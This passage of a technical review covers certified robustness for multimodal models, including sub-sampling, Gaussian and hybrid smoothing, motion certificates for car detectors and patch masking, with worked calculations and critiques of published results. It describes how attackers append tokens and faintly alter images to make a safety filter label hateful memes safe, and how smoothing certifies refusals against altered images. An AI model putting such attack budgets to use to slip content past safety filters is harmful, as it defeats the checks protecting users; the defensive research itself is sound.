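With 100 votes, the correction for many pixels lowers the ceiling for the main setting from 31 to 17 pixels in each image. With 1,000 votes, the ceiling is 30. Even a six-by-six square has 36 pixels, which is above all of these ceilings, so the certificate does not cover a sticker on a car or a printed patch on the road. It does cover an attacker or a fault that corrupts a few scattered pixels.

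The table also helps explain why MMCert beat the baseline. When the attacker concentrates on depth, the main setting has a much higher ceiling, as Wang and colleagues intended. At equal budgets the ceilings are nearly the same, so MMCert's lead there must come from more consistent votes. Varying sample sizes are a weak explanation for that lead, because the pooled method usually keeps within about 1% of 5,000 pixels from each image. Keeping more colour pixels could help, but at equal budgets MMCert did about as well with 5,000 + 5,000 as with 9,000 + 1,000. The two methods' models were also trained on differently drawn samples, which may account for some of the lead.

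SNE-RoadSeg computes the direction of a surface from neighbouring depth values. When a sample keeps only one depth pixel in 466, the chance that it includes any of a given pixel's eight neighbours is under 2%. Most of the computed directions would then be meaningless, and the model would have to rely on colour.

Computing the directions before sampling would preserve them but weaken the guarantee. One altered depth value can change nine directions, so a certificate for 31 altered directions would cover only about three isolated depth pixels. The theorem counts altered elements in whatever the method samples from, and the paper states its depth budget in raw pixels, so the method must sample before converting depth to directions. The model's certificates hold as stated only if the code follows this order.

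### Choosing the sampling rates

Keeping more elements gives the model more evidence and makes its votes more accurate, but it also makes each sample more likely to contain an altered element. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The last column gives the largest number of altered pixels for which at least half of the test images still had a correct, certified prediction.

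| Dataset and pixels per image | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 784 | 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| MNIST, 784 | 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| MNIST, 784 | 100 | 98.8% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,024 | 25 | 68.4% | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,024 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,024 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet, 50,176 | 500 | 52.8% | 0 |
| ImageNet, 50,176 | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 |
| ImageNet, 50,176 | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 |

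Certified robustness peaks at an intermediate sub-sample size, while clean accuracy keeps rising as the sub-sample grows. The defence lowers clean accuracy slightly on digits and much more on photographs. Comparable models without the defence scored 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet, about 15 points higher on each than the settings with the best certificates.

The loss of clean accuracy is harder to judge for MMCert. Wang and colleagues chose settings at which MMCert and the baseline had similar accuracy without an attack, but they did not compare either with an unprotected model. As a rough reference, the best version of the RAVDESS model by Chumachenko and colleagues scored 81.6% with both streams complete. A developer should report the unprotected model's accuracy next to the sub-sampled model's clean and certified accuracy.

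On RAVDESS, the number of video frames kept has the largest effect on the certifiable budget. With 1,000 sound samples and 100 unanimous votes, keeping three frames raises the largest certifiable budget from eight altered elements per stream to twelve, and keeping ten frames lowers it to four. At ten frames, no number of votes could certify a budget of eight. Halving the number of sound samples instead of changing the number of frames raises the budget only from eight to nine. Whether keeping three frames is worthwhile depends on how often the model can recognise an emotion from so few.

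With several streams, the developer also has to divide the sample between them. Wang and colleagues advise keeping fewer elements from the stream that the attacker can alter more, if clean accuracy does not suffer. Their road experiments support this. The three ratios they tried, from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of colour, performed similarly when the attacker's budgets for the two streams were equal, but 9:1 did best when the attacker could alter more depth pixels. One sentence in the paper reverses these ratios, wrongly implying that the 9:1 setting kept more depth pixels.

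A setting that protects one stream can leave another exposed. At 9,000 + 1,000, the ceiling against an attacker who concentrates on colour is 32 colour pixels and 8 depth pixels. For that threat, Wang and colleagues switched to 4,000 + 6,000, which raises the ceiling to 56 and 14. A deployed model has to use one setting without knowing which attack it will face, so its certified accuracy should come from that setting alone.

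A developer can reasonably start by fixing the threat model, then calculate $\rho$ for a range of settings and discard those where it is at or below one half. The developer can then train the remaining candidates and choose between them using clips or images outside the final test set. If none has acceptable clean accuracy, the method probably does not suit the task. It works best when many elements carry the same evidence, as video frames of one expression do. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the method certified none of the hateful memes tested, whose meaning often depends on a few words and details.

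### Added and deleted elements

An attacker may also add elements to a recording or remove some. Certifying against these attacks requires a smaller gap than certifying against altered elements, because only one side of the comparison changes.

If the attacker only deletes elements, every sample from the shortened clip was also a possible sample from the original. With $\rho$ again the chance that an original sample misses all the affected elements, the required gap is

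$$\underline{p_A} - \overline{p_B} > 1-\rho$$

If the attacker only adds elements, let $q$ be the chance that a sample from the lengthened clip misses all the additions. Such a sample is an ordinary sample of the clean clip. The winner therefore keeps a share of at least $q\,\underline{p_A}$, while the runner-up has at most $q\,\overline{p_B} + 1 - q$, which gives

$$\underline{p_A} - \overline{p_B} > \frac{1}{q} - 1$$

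The table applies the three conditions to RAVDESS with ten affected elements in each stream. The certified accuracies come from the paper, and the other figures follow from the theorem.

| Attack | Required gap at 10 + 10 | Certified accuracy | Largest budget 100 votes can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering | 0.93 | 0% | 8 + 8 |
| Adding | 0.78 | over 40% | 10 + 10 |
| Deleting | 0.46 | over 60% | 26 + 26 |

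Wang and colleagues conclude that altering elements is the strongest of the three attacks. This fits the theory, since altering an element amounts to deleting it and adding another. But the ranking is based on how much the proof has to allow for under each attack, and the paper does not compare how much damage real attacks of each kind do.

The scores also need an adjustment for a model that labels the points of a laser scan. Wang and colleagues count every added point as an error and assume that the attacker deletes points with correct certificates, which lowers the score on the remaining points.

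The figures for adding and deleting elements also depend on how the model handles time. The proof treats a stream as a collection of elements and assumes that a sample without any affected element gives the model the same input before and after the attack. Deleting the first video frame moves every other frame forward one place. If the model receives each sampled frame together with its position in the clip, its input changes even when the sample doesn't include the deleted frame, and the proof no longer applies. The certificates for altered elements do not have this problem, because altering a frame leaves every frame in its place.

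## Choosing a certificate for other kinds of attack

MMCert's certificates don't cover faint noise over a whole image or the movement of an object, because both alter far more elements than its budgets allow. Other methods cover some of these attacks, each with a different budget.

### Gaussian smoothing for faint changes

Gaussian smoothing adds normally distributed noise to every pixel value, runs the model on many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. The attack budget is measured as the Euclidean size of the attacker's change. Unlike CRMT's bound, Gaussian smoothing works with any model.

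If an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, the whole cloud of possible noisy copies moves by the same distance. When $r$ is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much. An answer with a vote share of $p_A$ on the clean image keeps a share of at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal value falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses that calculation. The certified radius is the distance at which this share falls to a threshold $\tau$:

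$$R = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

With noise of 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1, a vote share of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. A change of 8/255 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has a Euclidean size of about 12, 19 times the radius.

The provable radius grows slowly with the number of votes. If all the votes agree and the permitted error is one in 1,000, the radius is 0.75 with 100 votes, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.60 with 10,000. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, measured similar ratios on LLaVA 1.6, where 100 votes gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 votes and half of the radius from 10,000. The radius also grows in proportion to the noise, but reaching a radius of 12 with 10,000 unanimous votes would take noise of 3.8, almost four times the full range of a pixel,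 and no model could recognise much in such an image.

### Why separate guarantees for text and image do not combine

Hybrid smoothing, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in May 2026, certifies robustness to word changes and faint image changes together. For each vote, it replaces some tokens at random and adds Gaussian noise to the image.

Delattre and colleagues use a counterexample to show that certifying the text and the image separately does not guarantee robustness when both are attacked at once. In the counterexample, random noise turns the text into one of two versions, $a$ or $b$, and the attack makes $b$ more likely. The following numbers are invented.

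Suppose the clean text becomes $a$ 90% of the time and $b$ 10% of the time, while the attacked text becomes $a$ 60% of the time and $b$ 40%. The correct answer has a vote share of 0.9, the image noise is 0.5, and the attacker may move the image by 0.6, which is inside the radius of 0.64.

| What the attacker changes | Lowest possible share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.60 |
| Image | 0.53 |
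| Both | 0.44 |

The correct answer keeps its majority under either attack alone, but can lose it under both together. The model that does worst under the joint attack tolerates different amounts of image noise for different texts. With text $a$, it answers correctly unless the noise pushes the image more than 1.57 standard deviations in the attacker's direction. With text $b$, the cut-off is 0.07. A separate image certificate assumes the same cut-off for every text, so it misses this case.

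In the published counterexample, $a$ is as likely under attack as without it, and $b$ becomes much more likely. These cannot both be true if there are only two outcomes, because their probabilities must add up to 1. The argument still works if $a$ becomes less likely, as it does here.

### The hybrid theorem

The theorem considers every model that could have produced the measured vote share on the clean input, and finds the one that does worst under a given attack. Let $p(z)$ and $p'(z)$ be the chances that noise turns the clean text and the altered text into $z$, and let $\gamma(z) = p'(z)/p(z)$. For an image change of size $r$, define

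$$u(z) = \frac{r^2/2 + \sigma^2\big(\ln t - \ln \gamma(z)\big)}{\sigma r}$$

This is the cut-off on image noise for text $z$. The method first finds the one value of $t$ that reproduces the clean vote share, then calculates the share $V$ that remains under attack:

$$\sum_z p(z)\,\Phi\big(u(z)\big) = p_A, \qquad V = \sum_z p'(z)\,\Phi\big(u(z) - r/\sigma\big)$$

The certified share is the lowest $V$ over all texts the budget permits. A larger image change never raises $V$, so the method only has to compute $V$ at the full image budget. If the text does not change, every $\gamma(z)$ is 1 and the result is the Gaussian bound.

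Checking every possible text would be impractical. Delattre and colleagues avoid this by replacing tokens with others drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. All added phrases of the same length then give the same bound, so one calculation per length is enough.

### Tests on a safety filter

The main experiments used LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels a picture and its text as safe or unsafe. Delattre and colleagues selected 400 examples from the Hateful Memes dataset in which the picture and the text each looked safe alone but were unsafe together. The attacker could add tokens to the end of the text and faintly change the picture to get the pair labelled safe. The method used 10,000 votes and had a 25% chance of replacing each added token.

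A majority vote would not work with these settings. If the attacker adds one token, that token survives in 75% of the noisy copies, and the worst possible model would answer "safe" for all of those copies, so at most about 25% of the votes are guaranteed to be "unsafe". If the attacker adds five tokens, noise replaces all of them in only about 0.1% of copies. The filter therefore labels an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of the votes are "unsafe".

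This low threshold makes the radii much larger. With noise of 0.5 and a vote share of 0.9, the radius is 2.6 instead of 0.64, so a radius from this filter can't be compared with one from an ordinary classifier. The threshold might also cause false alarms, since one "unsafe" vote in 10,000 exceeds it. The main tests contain only unsafe combinations, so they don't measure how often the filter would flag harmless posts.

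| Method | Average image radius | Average number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid | 3.76, with one added token | 3.07 |

These averages cover 100 examples that at least one method could certify, so they leave out the hardest cases. Certified accuracy was 38% against three added tokens and an image change of 0.5. It was almost zero against five or more added tokens, even when the image barely changed.

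Protection was much weaker when the attacker could replace words anywhere in the text. The hybrid method certified robustness to an average of 0.33 changed tokens, compared with 1.02 for text-only smoothing. Random replacement throughout the text also reduced accuracy to 33% before any attack, compared with 91% when it affected only the added tokens. VQA would probably have the same problems because its questions are short.

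Delattre and colleagues also attacked 20 examples directly. Within the certified budgets, the attack raised the share of "safe" votes to an average of 74%, enough to flip a majority vote but far below the 99.995% needed to break the certificate. The paper defines the 74% as the share of trials in which the probability of "safe" crossed the threshold, but that would contradict the certificate, so it is presumably an average vote share.

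Certifying one input took about 500 seconds on an H100 data-centre GPU, compared with 156 seconds for image-only smoothing. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave smaller guarantees.

The same team, which developed a rival method, ran the test in which an MMCert-style method certified none of about 100 memes. Keeping half of the text tokens and image patches reduced the average "unsafe" share from 1.00 to 0.12, and keeping 5% reduced it to 0.018. The comparison is flawed because the baseline apparently faced a stricter threshold than the hybrid method. The paper reports that no example exceeded the threshold, but with an average of 0.12, some must have exceeded 0.0046%.

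A lower threshold would probably not have helped the baseline. Even certifying against a single altered element requires a share above 0.5 when the method keeps half the elements, and above 0.05 when it keeps 5%. The averages fall short in both cases. Training the filter on sub-sampled memes, as MMCert normally does, might have helped more.

### Certifying against a car that turns or moves

When the car ahead turns, the image changes by far more than any Gaussian radius. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the movement itself. It certifies camera and laser detectors against rotating the car ahead by up to 30 degrees in either direction, or placing it anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away.

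A detector's confidence and box coordinates are numbers, so COMMIT takes their median over noisy copies of the input instead of a majority vote. For rotation, it divides the range into 600 steps of 0.1 degrees. At each step, it adds Gaussian noise to the image and the laser points 1,000 times and records the outputs.

An angle between two steps gives an input slightly different from any that the method tested. Let $M_x$ be the largest such difference for the image and $M_p$ the largest for the laser points, with noise levels $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$. The median confidence at every angle is then at least the lowest value, over all the steps, of percentile

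$$q = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{M_x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{M_p^2}{\sigma_p^2}}\right)$$

If $M_x$ is 0.1, $M_p$ is 0.075 and both noise levels are 0.25, the square root is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.31. COMMIT would then guarantee the lowest of the 31st percentiles found across all steps. A similar calculation gives a range for each box coordinate, and these ranges give a minimum overlap with the true box.

Dividing each difference by its own noise level puts pixel values and metres on a common scale, so they can be added. The same arithmetic could certify an emotion model against faint changes to both face and voice. With a vote share of 0.9, it would allow a change of 1.28 noise levels in one stream alone, or 0.9 in both at once. The noise added to the voice would have to be quiet enough to preserve its tone, so the guarantee would cover only small changes to the sound.

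Huang and colleagues tested five detectors in the CARLA driving simulator, with 62 scenes for each type of movement. The table shows the share of scenes with a certificate over the full range. "Detected" means a confidence of at least 0.8, and "box" means an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5.

| Model and inputs | Detected, rotation | Box, rotation | Detected, shift | Box, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
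| MonoCon, camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND, laser | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs, both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv, both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net, both | 99.7% | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |

The paper highlights certified detection in every scene and certified boxes in 53% of them, but these results come from different models. FocalsConv had no certified boxes, and CLOCs had certified detection in only half the scenes. The 99.7% reported for MVX-Net must be an error, because 62 scenes cannot produce that percentage. The model also detected the car in only 93.5% of scenes under attack.

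The results support fusion for large rotations but not for every rotation. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, the laser-only model had certified boxes in all scenes, while CLOCs, the fusion model, had them in 69%. For rotations of up to 25 degrees, the laser-only model had them in no scenes and CLOCs had them in 68%.

The proof assumes that no position within a small step changes the input more than the ends of that step do. Huang and colleagues tested this assumption in experiments but did not prove it. The method also needs an image and a laser scan of the scene at every step, which a simulator can produce but a recording of a real road cannot. It can therefore certify test scenes before deployment but cannot check live sensor data on the road.

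### Free-form answers

Smoothing counts votes, so it needs answers that repeat. A VQA model that chooses from a fixed list can use Gaussian smoothing directly. A model that writes its own answers might describe the same pizza as having "8", "eight slices" or "eight pieces in total". If these are counted as different answers, they split the vote and none may reach a majority.

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) handles this for medical VQA by extracting a final answer from the model's text and counting only that answer, so the reasoning before it could still change under attack. The paper defines the certificate but reports no certified accuracies, and it describes the computation needed for large models as an open problem. Its main result, 84.45%, is accuracy under PGD, not certified accuracy.

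Seferis and colleagues use a second language model to group answers with the same meaning. If that model makes mistakes at a rate $\epsilon$, and $q$ is the lower bound on the winning group's share as the second model counts it, the bound on its true share is

$$p = \frac{q - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

They conclude that $q$ itself remains a safe lower bound whenever $\epsilon$ is below one half and $q$ is above it. However, the proof assumes only two groups and equal error rates in both directions. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are harmless, and the second model labels 20% of the harmful answers as harmless but never labels a harmless answer as harmful. It would count 52% of the answers as harmless, although most are harmful.

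Grouping ordinary VQA answers is even harder. The procedure compares each new answer with earlier ones, so the groups can depend on the order in which answers arrive. For example, "sofa" may match "couch" and "couch" may match "seat", while "sofa" and "seat" do not match. The certificate requires the groups to be the same before and after an attack.

Seferis and colleagues avoid this difficulty by sorting answers only into harmful and harmless. They certified that LLaVA 1.6 would keep refusing harmful requests when an attacker altered the accompanying image, although certification failed for at least one request because the model mostly complied with it. Processing 100 noisy copies of an image took 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors, and 1,000 copies took 38 seconds. The researchers kept the request fixed, so the guarantee does not cover rewording.

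Certifying against changes to a question has a deeper problem, because replacing one word can change the correct answer, as when "slices" becomes "plates". A useful certificate would have to cover only edits that preserve the meaning, which can't be identified simply by counting the changed words.

### Patches

Methods that certify against patches usually mask parts of the image, with enough masks that any patch of a stated size lies entirely under at least one. If the model labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, it can recover that label after an attack. It does so by finding a first mask under which its prediction stays the same whichever second mask it adds. A wrong prediction cannot stay the same under every second mask, because one of them covers the patch and restores the correct label.

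The proof does not depend on random votes, but it works only if the model can recognise an image with two masks on it. If a patch covers a quarter of the image, two masks, each large enough to hide it, can cover half. Voting-based defences also have trouble with large patches. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that two of them certified no images from ImageNet once the patch was 96 pixels wide, apart from a trivial guarantee.

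Newer work extends masking but does not remove the limit on patch size. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers images with several labels. *CertMask* (2025) needs computation that grows only linearly with the number of masks, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) certifies images that may already contain a patch, which earlier masking methods could not do. It reached 35.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet images containing a patch 16 pixels wide.

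Patches on the road often appear much wider than 16 pixels. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a one-metre patch on a car 15 metres ahead is about 47 pixels wide. The car would have to be about 44 metres away for the patch to be 16 pixels wide.

The closest result for a multi-input system is *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which certifies robots that act on camera images and a written instruction. The attacker may place any pattern inside a square of limited size in each camera view, but cannot change the instruction. The certificate guarantees that the robot's actions stay close to those it would choose with the attack masked out. It guarantees success at the task only if the robot can also complete it with two masks in place. The method does not cover the camera and laser detectors that Cheng and colleagues attacked with patches.

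### Matching the certificate to the task

The table lists the closest available certificate for each task. MMCert appears where sub-sampling is still the best match.

| Task | Threat covered | Guarantee | Cost | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA with a fixed answer list | Faint image change | Gaussian smoothing: same answer within a Euclidean radius | 100 to 10,000 runs per question | Changed questions, patches, 8/255 on every value |
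| VQA with free-form answers | Faint image change, if answers form fixed groups | Same group of answers | The same runs, plus a second model | Exact wording, reasoning, unclear groups |
| Safety filter for text and images | A few added tokens and a faint image change | Hybrid smoothing: the "unsafe" label stays | About 500 seconds per input | Most word replacements, longer additions |
| Emotion recognition | A few replaced video frames | MMCert: same emotion | 100 or more runs per clip | Faint noise over the whole clip |
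| Freespace detection | A few scattered pixels | MMCert: same label for each certified pixel | 100 or more runs per image pair | Patches, faint changes to the whole image |
| Detecting the car ahead | Rotation or shifting | COMMIT: minimum confidence or box overlap | 600,000 runs per scene for rotation | Patches, other movements |
| Robot control | One masked region per camera view | CertVLA: similar actions | Up to every pair of masks at each decision | Larger regions, changed instructions |

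Each of these certificates applies only to a particular way of running the model, so a developer can't simply collect several for one product. MMCert's certificate, for example, covers votes over sub-samples, while Gaussian smoothing's covers votes over noisy copies. If the deployed system votes over noisy copies, an MMCert certificate for the same underlying model doesn't apply. A claim to resist both faint noise and replaced video frames therefore needs a single proof for the system as deployed.
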